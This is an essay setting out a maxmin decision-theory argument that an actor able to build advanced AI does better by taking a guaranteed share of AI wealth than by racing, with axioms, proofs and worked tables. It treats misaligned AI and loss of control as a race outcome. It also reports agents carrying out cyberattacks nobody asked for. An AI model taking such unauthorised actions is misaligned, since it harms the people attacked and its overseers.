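# A guaranteed share of AI-enabled abundance or a race for dominance: the maxmin argument

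## The choice between a guaranteed share and a race

The maxmin argument for a guaranteed share concerns a choice that a state or company may face if it can build very advanced AI. It can race to build it first and hope to dominate, or it can accept an agreed portion of the wealth that AI makes possible. Racing might win far more, but it might also end with a rival in control, or with an AI system that nobody controls, and the actor cannot reliably estimate the odds of these outcomes. Under the maxmin rule (short for "maximising the minimum"), the actor judges each option by the least favourable odds it takes seriously and picks the one that does best. According to the argument, an actor that follows this rule should take the share, provided the share is large and secure enough.

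No published work appears to make the whole argument in this form. The version here is reconstructed from works on different subjects.

### The actor, its options and the outcomes

"Advanced AI" here means AI far more capable than today's systems. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research, and might raise the rate of economic growth by several orders of magnitude. The actor is any party with a realistic chance of building such machines first, which in practice means the United States, China, or one of a handful of leading laboratories.

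Treating a state or a company as a single decision-maker is a misleading simplification. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes on the long-term prospects of AI, points out in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand the uncertainty differently. An institution may hold several conflicting estimates simply because its members disagree.

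The actor can accept a guaranteed share or race. The guaranteed share is an agreed portion of AI-enabled wealth, which the actor receives whoever builds the technology. For now the share counts as a constant act, an option that yields the same utility however the world turns out. That is a strong assumption, since agreements break down and a disaster could destroy the wealth to be divided. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible in order to dominate, and it has three possible outcomes.

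- **Victory.** The actor builds advanced AI first, keeps control of it, and gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
- **Conquest.** A rival gains that advantage and subordinates the actor. A state could lose its independence this way, perhaps without any fighting; a company could end up at the mercy of a competitor or a government with a stronger system.
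- **Catastrophe.** Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, ruins everyone, including whoever was ahead.

The plausibility of a decisive strategic advantage is contested. Bostrom and colleagues say only that in some scenarios the first mover's advantages would be strong enough to produce one, and that the first mover could then determine the whole future. They also see a possible benefit, suggesting that an actor with such a lead might be able to stabilise a world heading for a catastrophic failure of coordination.

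Catastrophe should be counted among the outcomes of the race partly because racing may make it more likely. Developers who are trying to be first have reasons to spend less on safety research, refuse delays for testing, and avoid control methods that reduce performance. Bostrom and colleagues list all of these as effects of a race.

The scheme omits some possibilities. A real race might end in a long stalemate between two well-matched powers, and states don't have to choose strictly between sharing and racing. Drexler, for example, thinks they can begin to cooperate on verification and safety standards while still competing, and cooperate more fully later. A model with two options and three outcomes is still enough to show what the argument depends on, though critics can challenge each simplification.

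### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned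 that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

Governments have so far agreed to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The United States and China now have a dialogue on superintelligence, through which they are to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two countries are still competing for supremacy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve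 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these steps amounts to a guaranteed share. Pacing may lower the chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't settle who ends up with the wealth and power, and some of its supporters want it to leave the current ranking of competitors unchanged. Amodei, for example, wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing the United States' lead. Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but it still rejects a pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. An actor that fears both catastrophe and conquest has to find a way to weigh the first, as a reason to slow down, against the second, as a reason not to.

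### Utility and expected utility

Economists and philosophers usually weigh such choices using utilities, which are numbers that represent how much the actor values each outcome, given everything it cares about. The running example uses the following figures, which are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Victory | 1 |
| Guaranteed share | 0.45 |
| Status quo (the world as it is now) | 0.2 |
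| Conquest | 0.1 |
| Catastrophe | 0 |

The 0.45 means that the actor would be equally content with the share and with a lottery, at known odds, that gave it a 45% chance of victory and a 55% chance of catastrophe. The share need not be 45% of the wealth, since a fairly small slice of a very large total could have that value.

On the same reading, the figure for the status quo looks too low, because few governments would swap the present for a 20% chance of supremacy and an 80% chance of ruin. A more cautious government would assign a higher value to the status quo, and so to any share that improved on it. The example therefore, if anything, overstates the case for the race.

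The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the actor is sure that a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that if there is no catastrophe it has a 60% chance of victory. Its overall chances are then 54% for victory, 36% for conquest and 10% for catastrophe, and racing has an expected utility of

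0.54 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.576.

That is higher than 0.45, so the actor should race. But if the chance of catastrophe is 25% and the chance of victory if there is no catastrophe is 50%, victory and conquest each have a probability of 37.5%, the expected utility of racing falls to about 0.41, and the actor should take the share. Both pairs of odds fall within the ranges the example assumes, which are 5% to 30% for catastrophe in a race and 40% to 70% for victory if there is no catastrophe.

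Much of the appeal of a share comes from diminishing marginal utility, because each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. On the logarithmic scale that Drexler uses in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Bostrom and colleagues think power works similarly for typical individuals. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. It is less clear whether this also holds for governments or the people who run them.

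Diminishing marginal utility can favour a guaranteed share over a race even when everyone knows the odds. Suppose an actor can take a certain 50 units of wealth or enter a race with a 60% chance of winning 100 units and a 40% chance of winning nothing. The race has the higher average payoff, 60 units. But if the actor's utility is the square root of its wealth, the share gives a utility of about 7.1, while the race gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The actor would prefer any certain share above 36 units to the race. This preference is called risk aversion, and it results solely from the curve of the utility function.

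### Risk and ambiguity

The last example involved risk, which is uncertainty with known probabilities. Under ambiguity, the evidence does not fix a single probability. For example, betting on an ordinary coin involves risk, because it lands heads half the time, while betting on a badly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed involves ambiguity. Each bet pays $100 for a correct call and nothing otherwise.

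Some people would rather bet on the ordinary coin whichever side they have to call. They dislike not knowing the bent coin's odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Risk aversion cannot explain their choices. Both bets pay either $100 or nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less will choose the bet more likely to pay, however risk-averse they are. Someone who prefers the ordinary coin when calling heads is acting as if the bent coin had less than a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone who prefers the ordinary coin when calling tails is acting as if the bent coin had less than a 50% chance of landing tails. The two chances must add up to 100%, so no single probability fits both choices.

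Either attitude can occur without the other. A person who values every dollar equally would take a 60% chance of 100 units over a guaranteed 50, but might still avoid the bent coin. A person with the square-root utility would take the guaranteed 50, but might treat the bent coin as an even bet because they have no reason to favour either side.

The distinction matters for the race because the utilities in the table already reflect the actor's attitude to risk. If the actor knew that the chances were 54%, 36% and 10%, it should race, and marking the race down again for being a gamble would count the same caution twice. Ambiguity aversion can count against racing only if the actor does not know whether those chances or the second calculation's 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% are closer to the truth. That seems to be the actual situation, since there is no record of past AI races to show how often they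 end in victory.

One objection to treating the odds as unknown comes from Amodei's November essay, which rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. On this view, the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good point, and it limits what the running example can show, because "race" covers both careful and reckless racing. An actor that could race carefully would have better odds than one that could not, but it still would not know what those odds were. The evidence also leaves open how much a given precaution lowers the chance of catastrophe.

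### Where the parts of the argument come from

Drexler supplied two parts of the argument. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that a vast increase in resources, such as a thousandfold one, weakens the incentive to take more than a fair share. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning. Both essays favour cooperation, but neither relies on a formal rule for choosing when the odds are unknown. When Drexler weighs the losses from conflict against the gains from taking more, he uses expected value, which requires assigning odds.

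Bostrom and colleagues suggest that while nobody knows who will build advanced AI, most parties would gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the proceeds. Their reason is diminishing marginal utility, so the argument depends on risk aversion. They also argue that fairness requires giving everyone alive some of the benefit, because everyone is exposed to the danger, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. The maxmin argument appeals only to the actor's own interests, whatever those are, and not to fairness, so it would apply even to a government that didn't care about the girl.

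Recent formal work on racing does not fill this gap either. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can race or hold back when a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms know how the rate of disaster depends on how far capabilities have outrun safety, so in the terms used above, they face risk rather than ambiguity.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the maxmin decision rule in 1989 as a general account of choice when an actor can't assign a single probability to each outcome. Under the rule, the actor values each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probability assignments it takes seriously.

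## How maxmin expected utility ranks options

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986), the working paper behind their 1989 article, begins with a puzzle about bets that resembles the one about the bent coin. Two urns hold 100 balls each, each either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the bettor knows nothing about the mix in urn B. Someone draws a ball at random from each urn, and a bet on the right colour wins $100.

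Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than urn B. As with the bent coin, no single probability fits these preferences. Indifference between B's two colours implies a 50% chance of red, which would make a bet on B as good as a bet on A.

The urns come from Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, reported that most people he asked preferred the known urn and a small minority preferred the unknown one. His questioning was informal, though he noted that the economist John Chipman had found much the same in an experiment. Many people kept to their choices even after Ellsberg showed them that they conflicted with the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a reasonable person always acts on a single set of probabilities. Savage himself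 did the same when Ellsberg last tested him. This is decent evidence that the preference is more than a careless mistake, but it doesn't show that the preference is wise.

To explain the choices, Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that the bettor knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior, which assigns probabilities to all the ways the world might be. The bettor therefore uses several priors, together called a prior set. An option's lower value is its lowest expected utility over that set, and its upper value is its highest. Under the maxmin expected utility rule, the bettor chooses the option with the highest lower value.

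Suppose the bettor thinks the chance of drawing red from urn B is between 30% and 70%. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, the four bets compare as follows.

| Bet | Expected utility if B's chance of red is 30% | Expected utility if it is 70% | Lower value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red from A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black from A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red from B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
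| Black from B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rule reproduces the usual preferences because it ranks the colours equally within each urn and ranks A above B. The exact range doesn't matter as long as it extends equally far on both sides of 50%. A bettor whose range ran from 50% to 70% would value red from B at 0.5 and be happy to bet on it.

### The six axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which general conditions on an actor's preferences lead to the maxmin rule, because a formula that fits one puzzle might have little other support.

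In this framework, states are the different ways the world might be, and the actor is uncertain which one is true. Urn B has two states, one where a red ball is drawn and one where a black ball is drawn. An act assigns an outcome to every state, and the outcome may itself be a lottery with known odds. For example, a bet on urn A gives the same even-odds lottery whichever ball is drawn from urn B, so it is a constant act with respect to urn B.

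Two acts f and g can be combined into a mixture αf + (1 − α)g, with α between 0 and 1. In every state, the mixture gives the outcome of f with probability α and the outcome of g with probability 1 − α. Tossing a fair coin to decide between two bets is a mixture with α = ½. In the axioms below, f ≽ g means that the actor finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that it strictly prefers f to g, and f ∼ g means that it is indifferent between them.

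1. **Weak order.** For any f and g, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. The actor can compare any two options and never ranks options in a circle. This rules out a government that finds the share and the race simply incomparable.
2. **Certainty-independence.** For any f and g, any constant act h, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h. This rules out a change of mind when the actor mixes both options, in the same proportion, with the same constant act.
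3. **Continuity.** If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h. This rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. An actor that would not accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe in return for otherwise certain victory might violate it.
4. **Monotonicity.** If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g. This rules out rejecting an option that does at least as well as the alternative however the world turns out.
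5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f for any α strictly between 0 and 1. This rules out a taste for ambiguity. The minority who prefer urn B violate it if they are indifferent between B's colours, because tossing a coin to choose the colour would give them the same even odds as urn A, which they like less.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** It is not the case that f ≽ g for all f and g. This rules out an actor that is indifferent between everything.

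Monotonicity also rules out an actor that values the same outcome differently in different states. A government that values its wealth less when its rival is richer can satisfy the axiom only if each outcome's description includes the rival's wealth.

Most of these conditions are common in theories of choice, but the combination of certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion sets this theory apart. The ordinary independence axiom, which leads to expected utility with a single prior, is like certainty-independence except that h can be any act. The urn example shows why someone who dislikes ambiguity can't be expected to satisfy this stronger axiom.

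Suppose the bettor from the table can choose between a lottery with a known 32% chance of winning and a bet on red from urn B. The lottery's value is 0.32 and the bet's lowest value is 0.3, so the bettor prefers the lottery. Now suppose each option is mixed half and half with a bet on black from B. The mixture of red and black has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so its value is 0.5. The mixture of the lottery and black has a 16% chance of winning plus half the chance of black, which could be as low as 30%, so its lowest value is 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31. The bettor now prefers the mixture containing the bet on red, and this reversal violates ordinary independence.

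The reversal is reasonable because black wins exactly when red loses. Adding one to the other is a hedge, and it removes the ambiguity. As Gilboa and Schmeidler point out, ordinary independence ignores hedging. A constant act can't serve as a hedge because it does equally well in every state. If h is constant with utility c, then

lower value of αf + (1 − α)h = α × (lower value of f) + (1 − α) × c.

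Mixing with h therefore shrinks and shifts the values of all options in the same way, so their order stays the same. Ellsberg knew that hedging could affect his results, so his questions never let people choose both the urn and the colour freely. If they had, people could have hedged by tossing a coin to pick a colour for the unknown urn.

Even the weaker axiom is open to dispute. If α is very small, the mixtures in certainty-independence contain almost no ambiguity, and an actor might reasonably be less cautious about them. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) describes an alternative axiom, proposed in response by the economists Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, that holds α fixed and lets only the constant act vary. This allows a larger family of rules, which includes maxmin and the "multiplier preferences" that some macroeconomists use to model decision-makers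 who distrust their own models. An actor can therefore dislike ambiguity and satisfy a fairly demanding set of axioms without following the maxmin rule.

### From the axioms to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an actor's preferences satisfy axioms 1 to 5 exactly when there is a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of priors such that, for all acts f and g,

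f ≽ g if and only if min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)].

Here E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the prior P, and each minimum runs over all the priors in C. An actor satisfies the axioms if and only if it chooses as if it were comparing lower values.

"Closed" means that the set of priors includes its boundary, so there is always a worst prior. "Convex" means that the set includes every weighted average of its members. Suppose a government consults two panels of experts who disagree only about the chance of catastrophe, which one puts at 5% and the other at 30%. A convex set that contains both estimates must also contain every estimate in between. Adding these never changes an option's lowest expected utility, because expected utility under a weighted average of two priors is the same weighted average of the expected utilities under each, which can't be below the lower of the two.

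The utility function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the ranking. Setting catastrophe at 0 and victory at 1 in the running example is therefore only a choice of scale.

The prior set is unique if and only if axiom 6 holds. When it is unique, an observer could in principle work it out from the actor's choices. If a bettor is indifferent between red from urn B and a known 30% chance of winning, the lowest probability of red in the set is 30%. If the bettor is also indifferent between black from B and a known 30% chance, the highest probability of red is 70%. The theorem does not settle whether this range reflects the bettor's evidence about the urn or just caution.

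The proof starts with constant acts. For these, certainty-independence is the same as ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on choice with known odds supplies the utility function. For any other act, the remaining axioms ensure that some constant act is equally good, and the utility of that constant act becomes the value of the original one. I(a) denotes this value, where a is the list of utilities that the act yields in the various states. Certainty-independence then implies that I(ka) = kI(a) for any positive number k, and that adding a constant c to every utility raises the value by c. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b), so adding two lists of utilities state by state gives a list worth at least as much as the two separate values added together.

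The remaining step is to find the priors, which one can do on a graph when there are two states. Each act is a point, with its utility if the ball is red on the horizontal axis and its utility if the ball is black on the vertical axis. For any act b, the acts at least as good as b form a region with b on its boundary. The properties just derived guarantee that this boundary has no dents, so some straight line through b has the whole region on one side. The slope of this line gives the relative weights of red and black. Monotonicity guarantees that neither weight is negative, so the weights amount to a prior. Under this prior, the expected utility of b equals its value, and the expected utility of every other act is at least as high as that act's value. Repeating this for every act yields a set of priors, and each act's value is its lowest expected utility over that set.

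For the bettor in the table, the boundary consists of two straight lines that meet where red and black pay the same. One has the slope for a 30% chance of red and the other the slope for 70%. With more than two states, the argument uses a separation theorem instead of a straight line. The same theorem shows why the prior set is unique. If two different closed and convex sets gave the same ranking, one of them would contain a prior outside the other. Some act would then have different lower values under the two sets, and a constant act with a utility between those values would rank above it under one set and below it under the other.

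This derivation assumes that the actor can mix its options using known odds, which may seem awkward when the actor knows so few odds. *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) derives the same rule without that assumption. Its outcomes are plain prizes, such as amounts of money, rather than lotteries with known odds. To measure utility, it replaces mixtures with sequences of prizes in which each step up is worth the same to the actor.

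### Constant acts and changing priors

The value of a constant act doesn't depend on the prior set. If an act has utility c in every state, its expected utility under any prior is c multiplied by the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so its lower and upper values are both c. In the running example, the guaranteed share has a value of 0.45 whether the actor is nearly sure of the odds of a race or has almost no idea, as long as the share really is constant.

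Adding priors to the set can lower a non-constant act's minimum expected utility or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. If the bettor widens the range of probabilities for each colour in urn B to between 10% and 90%, the minimum expected utility of a bet on either colour falls from 0.3 to 0.1, while a bet on urn A is still worth 0.5. Greater ambiguity can therefore make a constant act more attractive relative to the alternatives without changing the act itself.

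The maxmin rule can also judge different options by different priors. The bettor values red from B as if the urn were 30% red and black from B as if it were 70% red, and no single pessimistic forecast would give both values. For an AI developer, a race looks worst under a prior that makes catastrophe likely and victory unlikely. Holding back without an agreement might look worst under a prior on which a rival will probably build advanced AI safely and use it for conquest. An actor could avoid both options without believing both priors at once.

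The rule ranks f above g only if f has the higher expected utility under at least one prior in the set. This holds under the prior that is worst for g, because g has its lower value there and f has at least its own lower value, which is higher. If f has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set, the rule always ranks f above g.

Judging each option separately can understate the value of a combination. Someone who holds both bets on urn B is certain to win $100, which has a utility of 1, but the lower values of the two bets add up to only 0.6. A hedge like this works only if the two options do badly in different states. An investor with stakes in two competing AI projects might be protected against uncertainty about which will win, but both stakes would be worthless if misaligned AI ruined everyone.

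### Wald's criterion

The maxmin rule is easy to confuse with an older one that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In the simplest form of Wald's rule, the actor ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) compares this form to worst-case analysis in computer science.

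Comparing only worst outcomes cannot explain the usual preferences about the urns. The worst outcome of all four bets is $0, so anyone using this criterion would be indifferent between them, as Ellsberg pointed out. The maxmin rule can distinguish the bets because it uses the information that urn A is half red.

Wald's criterion gives extreme results when applied to the race. A race might end in catastrophe, so its value is 0, however unlikely catastrophe is. Under the criterion, the actor should therefore accept any share with a utility above 0, even 0.01, which is worse than conquest. The actor also has no reason to race carefully, because a careful race and a reckless one have the same worst outcome. Under maxmin expected utility, care matters if it lowers the highest chance of catastrophe that the actor takes seriously.

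The two rules coincide when the prior set contains every probability distribution over the states, meaning the actor cannot rule out any prior. An option's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so it can't be lower than the utility of the worst one. It equals that utility under a prior that gives the worst state a probability of 100%. The lower value of each option is therefore the utility of its worst outcome.

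Wald's own work was closer to maxmin expected utility than the simple criterion suggests. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who must choose without knowing which probability distribution produced the data, and whose loss depends on both the decision and the true distribution. A minimax solution minimizes the largest expected loss. The worst case here is a probability distribution, much as in the maxmin rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if C is the set of distributions that might be true, their axioms imply Wald's criterion.

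Nehama identified two conditions that separate the simple criterion from maxmin expected utility. The first is that swapping the names of the states doesn't change the ranking. The second is that splitting a state in two doesn't change the ranking if every option has the same outcome in both halves. When there are at least three states, only the simple criterion satisfies both conditions and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

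Together these conditions describe an actor with no information about which states are more likely. They even rule out giving every state an equal probability, since splitting one of three states into two would reduce each probability from a third to a quarter and could change the ranking. An actor confident that a race has at most a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe has such information. It has no reason to treat catastrophe and survival as interchangeable, so it need not accept the conditions that lead to Wald's criterion.

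## The argument for the guaranteed share, step by step

The argument has four premises.

1. The share is a constant act with utility s.
2. The actor's evidence does not single out one prior, so the actor uses a prior set.
3. Under at least one prior in the set, conquest or catastrophe is likely enough to bring the expected utility of racing below s.
4. The actor follows the maxmin rule.

It follows that an actor choosing between the share and a race should take the share. The share is a constant act, so its lower value is s. The race's lower value can't exceed its expected utility under the unfavourable prior in premise 3, which is below s, so the maxmin rule selects the share.

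The theory assumes that the actor's choice does not affect how likely each state is, which Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, calls act-state independence. Racing seems to violate this assumption by changing the chance of catastrophe. One way to satisfy it is to let each state describe how a race would end if the actor entered one.

| | A race would end in victory | A race would end in conquest | A race would end in catastrophe |
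| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Guaranteed share | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first premise assumes that if a race would have ended in catastrophe, taking the share prevents the catastrophe, as the last entry in the bottom row shows. That would be false if a rival kept racing alone and caused the same disaster.

### What each premise contributes

If the share were not constant, it would also have a worst prior, and the actor would have to compare two uncertain options. Drexler's argument about abundance in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives a reason to expect s to be high, but a valuable share could still be insecure. Drexler also claims that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security, even if resources are divided unequally, but the essay leaves the defence of that claim to further work.

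The derivation does not need the second premise. If the prior set contained only one prior, the maxmin rule would amount to maximising expected utility, and the conclusion would still follow from the other three premises. The second premise matters because it makes the third much easier to accept. An actor that is sure of a 10% chance of catastrophe, and of a 60% chance of victory otherwise, values the race at 0.576 and can reject the argument immediately. An actor with a prior set can reject it only by claiming that no prior it takes seriously puts the race below the share, which requires a lot of confidence.

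In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues against such confidence partly on the grounds that states know little about each other. The Volt Typhoon hacking operation, for example, had penetrated critical US infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. But doubt about winning is not enough to establish the second premise, because someone who is certain that the odds are exactly even isn't confident of winning either, yet has a single prior. Drexler's point about second-order uncertainty supports the premise better. Nobody knows whether new surveillance methods or new AI capabilities will make the odds clearer or more obscure, so any exact figure is hard to defend.

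The philosopher Mark Kaplan has a more general reason for using a prior set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), he thinks that being forced to name a probability, such as 0.8, doesn't give someone a reason to believe it. He calls the demand for such figures "false precision".

The third premise is about the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers of racing: a rival might overtake the actor, the race might trigger a war, and humans might lose control of AI. The first and third correspond to conquest and catastrophe in the running example. Adding war, which the example leaves out, would make the race look worse. These dangers give an actor reason to include some priors unfavourable to racing, but whether those priors are unfavourable enough to satisfy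 the premise depends on the numbers.

The fourth premise is about how to choose, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Troffaes also describes the opposite rule, which ranks options by their upper values. An actor with the running example's prior set would race under that rule, because the upper value of racing is well above 0.45.

### The value of a race

Let q be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance of victory if it does not. Victory then has a probability of (1 − q)w, conquest (1 − q)(1 − w), and catastrophe q. Multiplying each probability by the utility of its outcome gives

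value of racing = (1 − q)w × 1 + (1 − q)(1 − w) × 0.1 + q × 0
= (1 − q)(w + 0.1(1 − w)).

The second factor is the value of a race that avoids catastrophe. It simplifies to 0.1 + 0.9w, because the actor gets at least 0.1, the value of being conquered, and gains another 0.9 if it wins.

In the running example, q is between 5% and 30% and w is between 40% and 70%. Suppose the prior set includes every combination of values within these ranges, which is the simplest of several possible shapes. Raising q always lowers the value of racing, and raising w always increases it. The worst prior therefore combines the highest q with the lowest w:

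lower value = (1 − 0.30)(0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60) = 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.322.

The best prior combines the lowest q with the highest w:

upper value = (1 − 0.05)(0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.95 × 0.73 = 0.6935, or about 0.694.

The middle prior uses the midpoint of each range, 17.5% and 55%:

middle value = (1 − 0.175)(0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 0.825 × 0.595 ≈ 0.491.

The table adds the two remaining extreme combinations.

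| q | w | Victory | Conquest | Catastrophe | Value of racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 40% | 28% | 42% | 30% | 0.322 |
| 5% | 40% | 38% | 57% | 5% | 0.437 |
| 17.5% | 55% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 17.5% | 0.491 |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 21% | 30% | 0.511 |
| 5% | 70% | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% | 0.694 |

With a share worth 0.45, all four premises hold and the maxmin actor settles, because 0.45 is more than 0.322. An actor with the same evidence and utilities would race if it maximised expected utility using the middle prior, because 0.491 is more than 0.45.

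If an actor treats every value in each range as equally likely, and q and w as independent, averaging over all the combinations gives 0.491, the same result as the middle prior. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who assigns probabilities to the priors can average them into a single prior, and an actor that uses that average to make decisions is back to maximising expected utility.

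The table also shows that doubts about winning can matter more than fear of misaligned AI. If w is 40%, the share is better than racing once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 2%. If w is 70%, that chance has to exceed about 38%, which is outside the range, so an actor that was sure that w was 70% would race even under the maxmin rule. This result depends on the invented ranges and the low value given to conquest, but it explains why the third premise mentions conquest as well as catastrophe.

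Other authors have published similar formulas. The closest is in an appendix by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on AI chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying or restricting their use. The appendix asks when a state would secretly break an agreement on AI. Cooperation has a utility of 1, winning a race has a utility of U(W), and both losing and catastrophe have a utility of 0. The state should keep to the agreement if

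U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1,

where P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe and P(W | D) is the chance of winning for the side that defects first. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, cooperation is better as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74%.

On the scale of the running example, an agreement in Aarne and Petrie's illustration is worth 1/1.5, or about 0.67, considerably more than a share worth 0.45. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes defection somewhat more tempting. The effect on the running example is modest. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the share beats the race if w is below 50% when conquest is valued at 0, or below about 44% when it is valued at 0.1.

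They also say in their appendix that cooperation is stable whatever the chance of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). But the inequality implies a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which equals 1/U(W) only when U(W) is 2. In the running example, the 1 − 1/U(W) threshold is 55%. Above it, the share would be better than racing, even for an actor sure to win if no catastrophe occurred.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a payoff formula similar to Aarne and Petrie's. It weights the winner's profits by the probability that the AI is aligned and the cost of a global disaster by the probability that it isn't, then subtracts the investment. Both formulas use a single figure for each probability. The maxmin argument replaces those figures with a set of priors.

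### Three zones

The race's lower and upper values divide the possible shares into three zones. The table splits the middle zone in two because the choice under the middle prior changes at a share of 0.491.

| Utility of the share | Better option under each prior | Choice using the middle prior | Maxmin choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.694 | Share under every prior | Share | Share |
| 0.491 to 0.694 | Depends on the prior | Share | Share |
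| 0.322 to 0.491 | Depends on the prior | Race | Share |
| Below 0.322 | Race under every prior | Race | Race |

If the share is worth more than 0.694, it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set, so the actor doesn't need the maxmin rule to choose it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior, because the actor can then convince others that it is right.

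Several arguments against racing amount to claims that the real choice is in this zone. In a deliberately stylised example in *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives winning a payoff of +100, mutual cooperation +95 and losing −100. On a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1, cooperation is worth 0.975, so even without any risk of catastrophe, a state would need more than a 97.5% chance of winning to prefer the race. Drexler admits that the five-point gap between winning and cooperating reflects material welfare, and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred territory. A government that cares greatly about these things might value the same agreement at much less than 0.694.

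Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without assigning payoffs. They argue that racing is in nobody's self-interest because it is more dangerous, and winning may be less beneficial, than its supporters believe, and because cooperation could also keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. If they are right, a government can reject racing without adopting any special rule for ambiguity. But they argue for cooperation in general, and a particular guaranteed share could still be too small.

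If the share is worth less than 0.322, the maxmin actor races. It would therefore reject a proposal that only preserved the status quo, which is worth 0.2 in the running example, even if the status quo were perfectly secure. The 0.2 figure is probably too low, so this is not strong evidence about real governments. But it shows that an actor can be very cautious about ambiguity and still race if the alternative is poor enough.

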